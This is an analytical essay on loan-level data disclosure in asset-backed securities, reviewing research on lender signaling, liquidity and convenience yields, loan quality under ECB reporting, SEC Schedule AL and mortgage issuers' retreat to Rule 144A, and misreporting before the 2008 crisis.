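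Holding a loan before selling it costs money because the lender has to fund it. A lender should be more willing to bear that cost for a loan it thinks is good. If buyers understand this, a long holding period signals quality in a way that a lender with bad loans would find expensive to copy.

Klee and Shin separated "hard" information, such as a credit score, from signs that the lender had learned something more about the borrower. An exception to the lender's usual rules, for example, suggests that somebody looked at the application and had a reason to approve it anyway. Lenders held loans with such exceptions 7 to 15 days longer, and they also held loans longer if they had verified the borrower's income. A credit score 96 points higher changed the holding time by only a hundredth of a day, because lenders had no need to signal a fact that was already in the file.

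The signal was accurate. When it was one standard deviation stronger, the odds that the lender would write off a loan within three months of securitization were 41 percent lower. Investors also responded to it, accepting a spread 0.15 percentage points smaller. That is more than the fall in yields that Neilson and colleagues attribute to the disclosure rule, although the two numbers measure different things.

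Exceptions and income checks are fields in the loan-level file, so lenders would have less reason to signal if every investor analyzed the file thoroughly. Klee and Shin suggest that some investors aren't paying attention. The prospectus has a few pages of summary statistics that anyone can read, usually including the average holding period, but using the full file takes programming skill. This fits the download figures if many investors collect the file but only some analyze it.

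Even a thorough reader may not learn why a lender made an exception, because the file may record only that it made one. The same code can mean different things depending on the lender. In New Century's prospectus before the crisis, many exceptions were a warning sign of careless lending. Among the car loans that Klee and Shin studied, exceptions seem to have meant that the lender knew something good about the borrower.

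Lenders can also use what they know after a deal has closed. In some European securities, the lender adds new loans to the pool as borrowers repay the old ones, and could choose its worst ones. Loan-level data gives outsiders a way to check for this. Fenner, Klein and Schlam used records from Europe's central loan-level repository to examine how lenders replenished 102 of these securities, backed by more than 1.7 million loans to small and medium-sized businesses.

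### The case for not looking

Some economists think that more information can be harmful for very safe debt, because people use such debt much like cash. A bank holding an AAA security wants to be able to sell it the same day, or pledge it for an overnight loan, without discussing what it is worth. This works best if neither side has studied the security and both know that studying it wouldn't be profitable. Dang, Gorton and Holmström, who developed this argument, call such debt information-insensitive.

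Publishing complex data can spoil this if only some investors can use it. Suppose there are 200 bonds, 196 worth $100 and four worth $80. If nobody can tell them apart, each bond trades at the average value, $99.60. Now suppose skilled investors own half of each kind and can use new loan-level data to identify the bad ones. They sell their two bad bonds and keep the rest. The other investors, who can't read the data, sell ten bonds at random because they need cash. On average, 0.2 of those ten are bad.

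A buyer now faces 12 bonds for sale, of which 2.2 are bad, so the average value is about $96.33. Someone who needs cash must accept more than $3 less for a bond that is almost certainly fine, and may decide not to sell. Trading mostly stops, even though the bonds are as good as before and the public knows more about them.

The problem in this example is that some investors are better able to use the data than others. If every investor could read it, each bond would trade at its own value. *(When) Does Transparency Reduce Liquidity?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) explains that nobody has an information advantage when everyone knows a great deal or when nobody knows anything. Problems arise when some investors know more than others, and a file with millions of values that only programmers can use can easily create that situation.

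But withholding the data doesn't guarantee that everyone stays equally ignorant. When investors start to worry about losses, the skilled ones will find other ways to investigate, and those who can't may refuse to buy at any price. Ignorance can therefore make the securities easier to sell at first but much harder to resell later. The issuer has little reason to care about resale, because by then it has already sold them.

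### Trading in European mortgage securities

*(When) Does transparency hurt liquidity?* (Balakrishnan, Ertan and Lee, 2020) tested the theory on European RMBS, using the European Central Bank's collateral rule of January 2013. The study followed 1,713 debt tranches from 2011 to 2014 and compared those with newly disclosed loans to those without. The strictest test compared securities from the same bank in the same month, which removes anything that affected all of a bank's securities equally.

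These securities trade privately, often by phone, and nobody publishes the volume, so Balakrishnan and colleagues combined three indirect measures of liquidity, or how easily investors can trade. Two estimate trading costs from the pattern of returns, and the third counts the days without any trades. On the combined scale, the liquidity of disclosed securities fell by 0.321 relative to the others, or 23 percent of a standard deviation. This does not mean that trading fell by 23 percent. Balakrishnan and colleagues put the decline at 14 percent in another version of the study, so the size of the effect depends on choices in the analysis.

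The differences between securities fit the theory better than the average decline does. Disclosure did no measurable harm when a security's investors had similar experience, measured by how many deals each had bought, but the decline was almost twice the average when their experience varied widely. The decline was also larger for securities with volatile prices, which are harder to value.

In the equity tranches, which take the first losses, disclosure had the opposite effect and liquidity rose by 0.784. Buyers of these tranches always have to investigate the loans, because even a few defaults cost them money. Public data replaced some of the private research that had given certain investors an advantage.

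An increase in pledging to the central bank doesn't seem to explain the fall in liquidity in 2013. The disclosed securities were the ones banks had pledged, and a security can't trade while it is tied up as collateral, so more pledging would have reduced liquidity regardless of disclosure. But the share of eligible securities that banks pledged rose only from 41 percent in 2012 to 43 percent in 2013. Banks also prefer to pledge their safest tranches, and the liquidity of those did not change.

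### AAA securities as collateral

Investors accept a lower yield on a security that is easy to sell or borrow against, and the yield they give up is called the convenience yield. If a bond's risk would justify a yield of 4 percent but investors accept 3.8 percent because they can turn it into cash at any time, its convenience yield is 0.2 percentage points.

Schmidt and Zhang (2024), in *Loan-Level Disclosure and the Convenience Yield of Asset-Backed Securities*, examined AAA tranches of American asset-backed securities before and after the November 2016 rule, which required issuers to update every loan record monthly. After the rule, the prices of these tranches became significantly more volatile. Investors then used them less as collateral for short-term borrowing, and the convenience yield fell significantly. This is probably because lenders want to be sure they can recover their money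 by selling the collateral. If its price is more volatile, they will want extra protection or a different security.

Balakrishnan and colleagues describe related changes found in an earlier version of the research. Trades in car-loan securities bunched around the dates when issuers published new data, liquidity fell over the longer term, and yields rose. We would expect the bunching if investors had begun to treat each monthly file as news. Having to keep up with that news would also mean they could no longer treat the securities like cash.

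Balakrishnan and colleagues found no change in the safest European tranches, while Schmidt and Zhang found harm among AAA tranches in the United States. The type of lender may explain some of this difference. A European bank could pledge its best securities to the central bank, which had asked for the loan-level data itself and set its own lending terms. An American investor who borrows against a car-loan security usually deals with a private lender, who can refuse the security if its price has become less steady. The two groups of securities also differ in other ways, since the European study includes mortgages and ends in 2014.

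### How both findings can be true

Neilson and colleagues found that disclosure lowered yields on car-loan securities, while the earlier version of Schmidt and Zhang's research found that yields rose. This looks like a contradiction, but a security's yield spread has several parts:

spread = expected losses + compensation for uncertainty − convenience yield

Disclosure can lower spreads by reducing the compensation investors demand for uncertainty, but it can also raise them by reducing the convenience yield. The first effect should be larger for junior tranches, whose holders worry most about what is in the pool. The second should be larger for AAA tranches, because investors rarely use junior tranches as a substitute for cash.

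In an invented deal with $900 million of AAA securities and $100 million of junior ones, the changes might look like this, in percentage points:

| | Losses and uncertainty | Convenience yield | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, before | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| AAA, after | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Junior, before | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Junior, after | 1.70 | 0 | 1.70 |

With disclosure, the issuer's annual cost above the Treasury rate rises from $5.60 million to $5.84 million. The average spread of the two tranches falls from 1.20 to 1.08 points, but that average gives them equal weight, and the AAA tranche is nine times as large.

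Neilson and colleagues measured the fall in yields across 1,966 individual tranches. An ordinary regression gives a small junior tranche as much weight as a huge AAA one, although most of the money in these deals is in the top tranches. Their result may therefore be compatible with an increase in what issuers pay overall, and it doesn't establish the SEC's prediction that disclosure would lower issuers' cost of capital.

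The finding about prediction is less affected, because investors can get better at demanding higher returns on the deals that turn out worse while also paying less for the convenience of AAA securities overall. The price findings are harder to reconcile. Neilson and colleagues found that spreads six months later were closer to their starting point, while Schmidt and Zhang found more volatility. The results may differ because the first covers all tranches and compares two points in time, while the second covers only AAA tranches and includes the movements in between.

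Whether the loss of convenience is bad depends partly on what made the securities convenient. AAA mortgage securities were very convenient before 2008, and then investors who had never examined the loans tried to sell at the same time. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that easy trading in good times could lead to bigger crashes later, in which case making trading somewhat harder might make the financial system safer. They leave open whether disclosure would also reduce liquidity in bad times, when investors most need to know which securities are sound.

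## Did lenders make better loans once each loan was reported?

Loan-level data was meant for investors, but having to report it probably also made banks in Europe lend more carefully. Small-business loans made under the European Central Bank's reporting rule defaulted less often than earlier ones, although the effect is less than half the headline figure in the fairest comparison. American car loans showed no such improvement.

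### Small-business loans in seven countries

*Enhancing loan quality through transparency* (Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2017) covers 974,717 loans to small and medium-sized firms, made from 2009 to 2014 by 37 banks in Spain, Italy, Belgium, France, Portugal, Germany and the Netherlands. The loans backed 73 deals. Banks already borrowing from the ECB against such deals had to start reporting in January 2013, and banks that began borrowing later had to start later. Each bank's files included loans made before it began reporting, so the researchers could compare those with the loans it made afterward, which were about 13 percent of the sample.

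| | Sample average | Difference for loans made under reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 7.00% | 2.01 points lower |
| Overdue payments, as a share of the balance | 0.92% | 0.20 points lower |
| Expected loss if the borrower defaults | 29.0% | 2.40 points lower |

The gap in defaults is 28.7 percent of the average default rate, which is large for a rule that only required banks to report information. These figures account for the interest rate, the collateral, the borrower's industry and whether the firm had borrowed from the same bank before. The result for overdue payments is less certain and meets only the loosest conventional standard of statistical significance.

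### What the checks rule out

Ertan and colleagues used deal fixed effects, which means they compared each loan only with others in the same deal. Since one bank usually makes all the loans in a deal, the result can't come from better banks lending more under reporting.

Timing is a harder problem because a loan from 2009 had up to five years to go bad, much of it during the euro crisis, while the newest loans were at most about a year and a half old when the data ended in June 2014. Ertan and colleagues say that accounting for a loan's age didn't change their results. A more convincing test uses only loans from the first half of 2013, which were about the same age and had faced the same economic conditions. Some banks had begun reporting by then and others had not. In this test, the gap in defaults shrinks to 0.9 percentage points, or 16.7 percent of the average for those loans, and the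 difference in expected losses is no longer significant. The early reporters also had more bad loans and lower returns than the banks that joined later, so they weren't the healthier banks.

This test apparently keeps the deal fixed effects, which would remove most of the differences between banks. Much of the 0.9 points may therefore come from banks that started reporting partway through those six months.

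Among the 24 banks that had borrowed from the ECB before 2013, the gap was 2.1 points. The ECB was already monitoring these banks, so closer monitoring of its borrowers, regardless of what they reported, probably doesn't explain the gap. These banks also had no choice about when to start reporting, so they couldn't have waited until their loans looked good.

Finally, banks do not seem to have kept making the same loans and pledged only the good ones. That would have left the bad loans on their own books, and investors should then have seen the banks as riskier. Ertan and colleagues found that the cost of credit default swaps, which insure against a bank failing to pay its debts, fell by about half a percentage point, or roughly a fifth, after the 11 banks with usable data began reporting. Yields on the banks' bonds fell by 0.36 points. At 13 banks with quarterly accounts, the loan book as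 a whole did not get worse.

I would put the least weight on this last check.

A year's small-business lending came to only about 5 percent of bank assets, so a bank could have kept back quite a few bad loans without alarming anyone. For the same reason, better small-business loans can hardly explain a fall of half a percentage point in the cost of insuring a whole bank. Ertan and colleagues also compared reporting banks with similar banks that didn't report, and estimated a fall in bond yields of 2.9 percentage points when the average yield was about 3 percent. An effect that large suggests the estimate included the effect of something else, perhaps the easing of the euro crisis.

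None of the checks corrects for the short follow-up. The loans had about three and a half years left to run on average, and some of the newer ones may have gone bad after the follow-up ended.

### Learning by collecting and discipline by outsiders

Suppose a café in Seville applies for a loan. The reporting template has fields for the borrower's sales and debts, so the loan officer asks for them, sees that the café owes more than it can repay, and rejects the application. The bank learns this by collecting the data, even if nobody outside the bank reads it.

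Loan-level reporting also lets outsiders discipline lenders. An analyst could compare two banks' loans to cafés in Seville and see that one bank's borrowers default twice as often. A bank that expects such comparisons has a reason to lend carefully, even if it learns nothing new about its borrowers.

Decent evidence suggests that lenders learned from the reporting. Specialists at two large banks and staff at the European DataWarehouse told the researchers that banks had never collected some of the required information and had kept some on paper or in local branches' systems. The template had 113 fields, 48 of them mandatory, and banks filled in 88 on average. Loans improved more where the records were more complete. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of completeness was associated with a further fall of 1 percentage point in the default probability. The improvement was smaller where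 banks more often entered the code meaning that their lending criteria didn't require the information.

Nobody could observe what the banks collected before 2013, so a full record may come from a bank that was well run all along and was improving for other reasons.

To test for discipline, Ertan and colleagues counted the comparable loans that other banks had reported, meaning loans from the same year to firms in the same industry and postal area. The count averaged 142, and moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a further fall of 0.4 points in the default probability. But banks could read the data too, so a bank with many comparable loans might have learned from its rivals' mistakes, as Ertan and colleagues acknowledge. The test therefore can't separate discipline from learning.

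It is also unclear who would have pressed lenders to make better loans. After 2009, European banks kept about 90 percent of their new small-business securities. The ECB was the main taker. It accepted the securities as collateral, and had cut the minimum rating it required from AAA in 2010 to BBB− in 2012. Other investors still held older deals and the banks' own bonds, and more than 160 institutions subscribed to the data, so someone was probably checking it, but with less at stake than the buyers of a new deal would have had.

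The American evidence also suggests that reporting improves loans mainly by teaching lenders. Neilson and colleagues found no significant change in default rates on car loans after the SEC's rule took effect. If pressure from investors were the main force, car loans should have improved more than European business loans, because outside investors were buying the car-loan deals with their own money. But car lenders already had the records, so they learned little from compiling them. The comparison is rough because it involves different kinds of loans and the American study measured defaults only six months after each sale.

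If lenders improved mainly because they learned from filling in the template, the case for disclosure depends less on whether outsiders read the reports. It still depends on the template asking for something the reporting firm doesn't already know.

### Cheaper funding and refused borrowers

A bank can lower its default rate by judging borrowers better or by refusing more of them. Suppose it makes 200 loans and 14 default, a rate of 7 percent. If it instead refuses the 20 riskiest applicants, five of whom would have defaulted, the rate falls to 5 percent (9 of 180), but 15 firms that would have repaid get no loan. That drop is about the size of the improvement in the European data.

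Ertan and colleagues warn that banks may have cut lending to heavily indebted companies in this way, and that the costs of disclosure could exceed the benefits. They can't settle this with their data, because loan files don't include the applicants a bank refused.

Cheaper funding would instead let banks lend more. The lower bond yields are some evidence that funding became cheaper, subject to the doubts already mentioned. The banks' bonds also became easier to trade. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices narrowed by about a quarter, although this result is only weakly significant in the comparison with similar banks. Mortgage securities became harder to trade under the same ECB rule. Both results can be true because an investor in a bank's bonds needs only a general idea of how well the bank lends, not an analysis of each loan.

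Research on other kinds of disclosure doesn't settle how disclosure affects credit supply either. *Lifting the Banking Veil* (Kang, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2020) cites several studies in which sharing credit information gave borrowers better access to loans. It also cites one in which lenders who shared bad news about a firm cut its credit because they expected other lenders to do the same, which made financial distress more common.

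### Loan terms became more alike

Kang and colleagues mainly studied an effect that the ECB had not planned. They examined 2.6 million home mortgages that 49 banks in six countries made between 2009 and 2017. They calculated how far each mortgage's terms were from the average for loans the same bank had made for the same purpose in other regions of the country during the previous quarter.

Once a bank began reporting, the gap in interest rates shrank by 41.9 percent. If a bank's rates in Lille had differed from its average elsewhere by 0.50 percentage points, a fall of that size would reduce the difference to 0.29. The gaps in loan-to-value ratios and loan lengths each shrank by about 10 percent. The results for interest rates held up in nearly all the checks, including one limited to loans from 2011 to 2014, but those for loan-to-value ratios often did not.

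Learning seems to be part of the explanation here too. Terms generally converged more at banks with weak internal reporting systems, which had the most to gain from putting every branch's loans in one file. In an earlier draft, Kang and colleagues found that terms converged more at branches whose peers were harder to reach. Pressure from regulators probably also contributed, since interest rates converged more at banks that had been charging low-income borrowers unusually high rates.

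Whether convergence is good depends on why the terms differed. If two similar households pay different rates because they walked into different branches, the difference serves no purpose. If a loan officer charges more in a town whose only factory is about to close, it does. The evidence mostly favors the first explanation. In five of nine tests, branches with many defaults moved toward the terms of branches with fewer. Borrowers got lower rates and longer loans on average, especially at the banks whose terms converged most, and those banks had fewer bad loans without being less profitable. (A longer loan is a mixed blessing, since the monthly payment is lower but the total interest may be higher.)

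Lenders who judge borrowers the same way risk all being wrong at the same time. If ten banks each use their own method, and their chances of being badly wrong in a recession average 10 percent, then on average one bank gets into trouble per recession. All ten almost never do at once, provided their errors are independent. If they all copy the best method among them, which has only a 5 percent chance of failing, the average falls to half a bank, but all ten get into trouble in one recession in 20.

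This matters less within a single bank, because its branches already share the same capital. It matters more between banks, and Kang and colleagues found convergence there as well. Interest rates on mortgages from different banks in the same region became 48 percent more similar, and the lengths of the loans 21 percent more similar. Similar loan terms are what we would expect if the banks had come to judge borrowers in the same way, though they don't prove it. The paper mentions greater exposure to economic shocks as a possible drawback that it didn't study. Most of the loans made under the rule date from the recovery after 2013, so they had not been through a deep recession when the data ended.

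## Why did mortgage issuers stay out of the public regime?

No private issuer has ever filed Schedule AL's home-mortgage template. In 2004, 52 issuers sold registered private-label RMBS, which come from private firms rather than the government-backed agencies Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Ginnie Mae. Only one issuer has sold any since 2009, and none has since June 2013. The SEC published these figures in a September 2025 concept release, a request for comment that precedes any proposed rule.

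Private firms still sell mortgage securities, but about 90 percent of private-label deals between 2014 and 2024 were Rule 144A offerings, according to the Structured Finance Association (2025), a trade group whose members include issuers and investors. Issuers often blame the empty public market on Schedule AL, which has 270 fields. The template probably helps keep them away, but it didn't cause them to leave. Data missing from the template may also be a bigger obstacle than the fields it requires.

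### Issuers left before the rule existed

Registered offerings of private RMBS stopped more than a year before the SEC adopted its loan-level reporting rules. That timing weakens SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda's argument, reported in *SEC Seeks Feedback on Expanding Access to RMBS Markets*, that the lack of registered offerings since 2014 suggests the agency's approach "does not work". Private issuers registered $12.2 billion of RMBS in 2008 and none in 2009, and the SEC didn't propose loan-level reporting until April 2010. Offerings recovered slightly, to $4 billion in 2013, and then stopped. Even after the SEC adopted the rules, issuers had until November 2016 to start reporting loan by loan. No issuer sold mortgage securities to the public in the more than three years between the last 2013 deals and that deadline, even though they could have done so without filling in any of the 270 fields.

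Issuers could anticipate the rule, so a bank had little reason to rebuild a public mortgage program in 2014 if it would have to overhaul its systems two years later. The Structured Finance Association says the requirements discouraged firms from investing in those systems. This might explain why the 2013 recovery didn't last, but it can't explain the fall from 52 issuers to one.

The financial crisis and the agencies better explain why mortgage issuers stayed out of the public regime. The agencies issued 92 percent of single-family mortgage securities in 2024. The SEC lists several possible reasons for their dominance, including that their securities are easy to trade and that some investors believe the government guarantees them. Agency securities are also exempt from SEC registration, so the agencies don't have to fill in Schedule AL.

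The agencies' dominance explains why the private market is small, but not why the issuers of the other 8 percent sell almost entirely under Rule 144A, except that a small market makes it harder to recover the fixed costs of registering. The template matters for this second question.

Car lenders are subject to the same regime, and many kept registering. Their template has 72 fields. The mortgage template has 270, but only 105 apply to every mortgage, so the difference in length is smaller than the totals suggest. SIFMA (2025), a trade association for investment banks, brokers and asset managers, replies that some car-loan issuers have also given up registration, and that the Rule 144A share of both car-loan and credit-card securities has generally risen since 2014. But Schedule AL has never covered credit cards, so if card issuers are also moving to the private market, something other than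 loan-level data must explain at least part of the shift.

### Bad fields, costs and lawsuits

SIFMA calls the loan-level requirements "a primary reason" for the absence of registered deals, though not the only one. Its best examples concern particular fields:

- One field asks for the borrower's latest credit score if any party to the deal, or any affiliate of one, has obtained a new score. If large banks act as sponsor, trustee and custodian, each would have to search all its business lines every month in case some unrelated department had checked the borrower's credit.
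- Another asks about junior loans secured on the same home "if obtained or available". A title report can always reveal these. It costs little for one house, but ordering one every month for every house in a pool would make the deal unprofitable.
- A third asks who originated the loan. SIFMA says it is unclear whether this means the lender named in the mortgage note, a correspondent lender or whoever funded the loan.

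The SEC could fix these defects by rewriting the fields. Existing rules let an issuer omit information that is unknown and not reasonably available, but the issuer has to explain the burden for each omission, and SIFMA worries that someone could call the omission unreasonable in hindsight.

SIFMA's proposal to let issuers define every field themselves is much worse. SIFMA correctly points out that a term such as "cash-out refinance" can mean different things at different firms, but that is the reason to have a common definition.

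The costs SIFMA itemizes are modest for a large deal. Registering $500 million of securities costs $69,050 in SEC fees. Formatting and filing the data costs $1,000 to $2,000 a month, or up to $24,000 a year. Converting private-deal documents for public use would cost an issuer another $250,000 to $500,000 or more in legal fees. At the top of these ranges, the first deal would cost about $593,000 in its first year, or 0.12 percent of its value. A later deal that reused the legal work would cost about $93,000, or less than 0.02 percent. If access to more buyers reduced the yield by only 0.05 percentage points, the issuer would save $250,000 a year at first.

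Issuers would also have to pay for staff, accountants and data on their earlier pools, and the reporting could last for 30 years under rules that might get stricter. Even so, filing costs alone seem unlikely to keep every issuer out.

Legal liability is a more plausible deterrent. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers in a registered offering sue the issuer over a material error or omission without proving that it was careless. Section 11 does not cover Rule 144A offerings. A pool of 1,000 mortgages with 105 fields each contains 105,000 values, so about ten would be wrong even if the issuer got 99.99 percent right. Some values are also matters of judgment. An appraisal is an opinion, and a borrower's debt-to-income ratio depends on whether the lender counts seasonal income or bonuses.

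Ten errors in a pool that size would rarely mislead anyone, but SIFMA says a plaintiff could argue that the SEC made every value material by requiring it. Both trade groups want the SEC to confirm that materiality depends on the data as a whole. That seems a small concession. But car lenders file millions of values under the same liability and still register deals, which suggests that the change wouldn't be enough to bring mortgage issuers back.

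A bank that sells several kinds of securities has another reason to be cautious about registering a mortgage deal. According to SIFMA, if the deal broke the fast-track conditions on reviewing loans or resolving disputes, the bank's affiliates could also lose access to the fast track, including those that sell other types of ABS. Under Rule 144A, the bank can complete a mortgage deal in as little as two weeks with almost no SEC filings.

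### The zip code problem

The SEC had asked about the template once before, in October 2019, when its chairman, Jay Clayton, invited comments on whether the mortgage fields were keeping issuers away. The Treasury Department had recommended a review of those fields the previous month. The SEC received nine letters, and only five dealt with the substance. That is a small response for a rule said to be holding back a whole market, although a trade association's letter can represent many firms.

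In one of the letters, four industry groups asked the SEC to drop fields, including those on foreclosures, losses and mortgage insurance claims. They variously described these fields as unobtainable, unverifiable or immaterial. Losses on a mortgage, however, seem material to anyone who owns a share of it. The groups also asked for more detail on borrowers' incomes and jobs and on the location and value of their homes, and for more than ten fields on credit scores alone. Investors in private deals were already receiving this information.

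The length of the template can't be the whole problem. In April 2025 Michael Bright, the chief executive of the Structured Finance Association, complained of "too many data fields". But in its November letter to the SEC, the first reason the association gave was that investors want information that Schedule AL doesn't include and that issuers can't safely publish.

The main example is the five-digit zip code, which lets an investor tell whether a house is in a flood plain or an earthquake zone. Schedule AL gives only the first two digits, and the whole country has fewer than 99 two-digit codes. An issuer that wanted to give investors the full code in a registered deal would also have to publish it, because SEC rules don't let issuers share extra loan data confidentially.

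A public file might, for example, list a $388,000 mortgage from March 2025 with a loan-to-value ratio of 80 percent, which implies a house price of $485,000. Some local governments publish addresses, sale prices and closing dates. If only one house in the zip code sold for $485,000 that month, anyone can find the address and probably the owner's name. The rest of the record then reveals that person's credit score, income, debts and missed payments. Removing names and Social Security numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining fields can identify the borrower when combined with public sales records. Car loans are less exposed, because local governments don't publish the price of each car with its owner's address.

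The SEC spent four years on this conflict. In 2010 it proposed disclosing each home's metropolitan area instead of its zip code. Some commenters said this was too vague, and one warned that investors would pay less for the securities, which could make mortgages more expensive. Privacy groups warned that the data could be matched with public records. In 2014 the SEC's staff suggested keeping sensitive data on websites run by the issuers, but few commenters liked the idea, partly because issuers might become liable under privacy law. The SEC settled on disclosing two digits of the zip code, and acknowledged that this would reduce the risk of identifying borrowers but not eliminate it.

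The private market uses restricted access instead. To get the full file, an investor usually clicks to accept an agreement to treat the data as personal information, protect it and not contact the borrowers. In some deals, investors who decline can get a version without the zip code, original loan amount or origination date. Data vendors also sell access to many of the files, usually with three-digit zip codes.

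This is a reasonable way to protect borrowers, but it doesn't treat all investors equally. The Structured Finance Association's investor members want a standard agreement, because issuers add their own terms and the legal review can delay access. Some also worry about resale, because a fund that received full zip codes when it bought a security can't be sure a later buyer will get them, and may decide it shouldn't trade while it knows more than the buyer.

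The two trade groups disagree about how to bring this arrangement into the public market. SIFMA wants the SEC to run a restricted website for zip codes, credit scores, incomes and assets, leaving only "limited, non-sensitive" fields public. The Structured Finance Association would keep credit scores and incomes public but remove the original loan amount and origination date, which make matching easy. Issuers could then give institutional investors those two fields and the full zip code privately.

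The association's choice of public fields is better, since outsiders could still see risk layering across a pool. For the restricted data, SIFMA's proposal for a single SEC website is better because investors would not have to negotiate access for each deal. Either plan would need legal work. In 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that disclosing loan data would not make issuers credit-reporting agencies, but its advice assumed that investors needed the data and that the SEC would publish it.

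Mortgage investors in private deals negotiate for loan-level data, so they aren't limited to the averages investors got in 2006. In some respects they get more data than Schedule AL would give them. The loss falls mainly on people outside the deals. A researcher or a small fund can download data on every car loan in a registered deal for free, but has to pay a vendor for mortgage data. The SEC also can't require a common format for a market it has left alone since dropping its plan to cover Rule 144A deals.

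### What competitors could learn

Some lenders also feared revealing their trade secrets. A file that lists each borrower's credit score, income, loan-to-value ratio and interest rate contains much of what a competitor needs to work out how the lender prices risk. The competitor could fit a formula that predicts the interest rate from the other fields, then offer a slightly lower rate to the most profitable borrowers.

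Neilson and colleagues reported that car lenders objected to the SEC that competitors could use the data to copy them. The concern was plausible. When European banks began reporting their mortgages, interest rates at different banks in the same region became much more alike, though copying is only one possible reason. But the file omits the applicants a lender refused, which is a large gap for a competitor trying to copy that lender. Many car lenders also kept selling registered deals despite the risk, so the fear of copying is a weak explanation for why mortgage issuers stayed out.

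### "Provide or explain"

A "provide or explain" rule would make unobtainable fields less of a problem by letting an issuer omit any loan-level field if it explained why. The SEC rejected this in 2014 because issuers could end up disclosing different amounts. It raised the idea again in 2025, asking, among other things, what limits such a rule would need and how it would affect investors' models.

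Suppose 60 loans in a pool combine a low credit score with a high loan-to-value ratio, and an investor wants to know how many of those borrowers also have unverified incomes. If the issuer reports income verification status for 40 of the loans, 10 of them unverified, and enters "not available" for the other 20, the answer is between 10 and 30. If the issuer drops the field and explains the omission in a paragraph about its old computer system, the answer could be anything from 0 to 60, even if the explanation is honest.

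The Structured Finance Association also doubts that "provide or explain" would work, saying it would be hard to define, make data less comparable and leave issuers unsure whether they were complying. It prefers set answers such as "not obtainable" and "unknown" where justified, much like the European "no data" codes. Set answers are the better solution if the SEC limits how often issuers can use them, as European regulators do.

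### No new rule yet

Eight trade groups told the SEC in December 2025 that they support changes to make registration more feasible while protecting investors and borrowers' privacy. Their letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trade Letter on Reg AB2 Concept Release* (2025), argues that more buyers would mean more money for mortgages and lower costs for borrowers. It also calls the existing Rule 144A market "robust", so the issuers among their members can evidently manage without a public market.

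In July 2026 the federal regulatory agenda gave October as the target date for a proposed rule, according to *Administration Posts Updated Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a notice from CREFC, a trade group for commercial real estate finance. At the end of that month the SEC's page on the subject still listed only the concept release, and no proposal appears to have followed by early December.

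## Were the reported facts true?

Before 2008, the reported facts were often false. Data vendors already sold loan-by-loan files on most private mortgage securities, and researchers later matched those files with other records of the same borrowers and houses. They found signs of false entries in 7 to 48 percent of loans, depending on which entries they checked and how. A standard template would not have prevented this, because a lender can enter the code for "owner-occupied" even when the borrower rents the house out.

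### Hidden debts and inflated houses

Suppose a borrower has a $240,000 mortgage on a house appraised at $300,000, so the file lists a loan-to-value ratio of 80 percent. If the borrower also has a $60,000 second mortgage that the file omits, the debts equal the whole appraised value. If the appraiser overstated that value by $40,000 as well, the borrower owes 115 percent of what the house is worth, while the file still lists 80 percent.

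*Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) compared what sellers told investors with a credit bureau's records on the same borrowers to find hidden second mortgages. Sellers had misstated the borrower's equity in 7 to 14 percent of loans, and those loans defaulted at a rate 70 percent higher than similar ones. A 2013 version also looked for borrowers who were reported as living in the house but had an address elsewhere. About one loan in ten had at least one of the two defects.

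Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, used property records to look for the same two problems, and checked for a third by comparing each appraisal with a statistical estimate of the house's value. About 48 percent of loans had at least one of the three warning signs, and misreporting was associated with a 51 percent higher likelihood of delinquency.

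The 48 percent figure needs careful interpretation because an appraisal is an opinion, whereas the existence of a second mortgage is a matter of fact. Some honest appraisals will be too high by chance, and a statistical estimate can be wrong too. The other two defects turned up in only about a tenth of loans in the 2013 study, so appraisals probably account for most of the gap between that share and 48 percent.

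Another dataset supports the lower figures. Yavas and Zhu used records from mortgage servicers in *Misreporting of Second Liens in Portfolio Mortgages and Privately Securitized Mortgages*, a preliminary draft. They found that over 33 percent of privately securitized loans had a second mortgage, and that lenders had underreported more than 40 percent of the second mortgages in the whole sample. If that share also holds for the securitized loans, about 13 percent of them had a hidden second mortgage. Yavas and Zhu also found underreporting among loans that banks had kept, so selling the loans can't be the only cause.

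In two thirds of the unreported second mortgages that Griffin and Maturana found, the same lender had also made the first mortgage, so it had a record of the second loan even if the borrower tried to hide it. Misreporting was about as common among loans with full documentation as among those with little, so insisting on full paperwork gave investors little protection. Piskorski and colleagues concluded that the false information probably entered late in the chain between borrower and investor. They found it in securities from every reputable seller.

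The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) accepts that some of the data might be false but argues that this had little or no effect on investors' decisions. The argument is worth taking seriously because an investor who forecasts defaults from older loans doesn't need every entry to be true. If a tenth of the loans listed at an 80 percent loan-to-value ratio were misreported in the old data and a tenth are in the new data, the old default rate for loans listed at 80 percent already reflects the false entries.

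This works only if the share of false entries stays the same from year to year and from pool to pool, and it didn't. The 2013 version of the mortgage study found that misreporting peaked in 2006, and Griffin and Maturana found that differences in misreporting explained much of the difference in losses between pools. So the false entries hid information that investors would have wanted. It is harder to say whether they would have acted on it, since someone who expected house prices to keep rising might have bought the securities anyway.

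### How true entries lose their meaning

A file can mislead investors even if every value in it is correct. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, describe how this happens when lenders start selling their loans:

1. A lender that keeps its loans uses everything it knows about an applicant, including facts that no report contains, such as whether the applicant's employer is about to close.
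2. Investors fit a statistical model to those loans. The model can use only the reported variables, such as the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio.
3. Investors use the model to decide what to pay, so two loans with the same reported values fetch the same price.
4. The lender no longer gains anything by acting on the unreported facts, and it stops doing so.
5. Among borrowers with the same reported values, more of the weak ones now get loans. The model was right about the old borrowers and is too optimistic about the new ones.

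Suppose 100 applicants all have a credit score of 640 and want a loan for 85 percent of the value of a house. Sixty have secure jobs and a 5 percent chance of default. The other 40 have insecure jobs and a 20 percent chance, but the loan data has no field for job security. A lender that keeps its loans accepts only the first 60, and three of them default. A model fitted to these loans predicts that 5 percent of such loans will default. Once the lender can sell every loan at the same price, it accepts all 100, and 11 default instead of the predicted five, even though everyone reported the facts truthfully.

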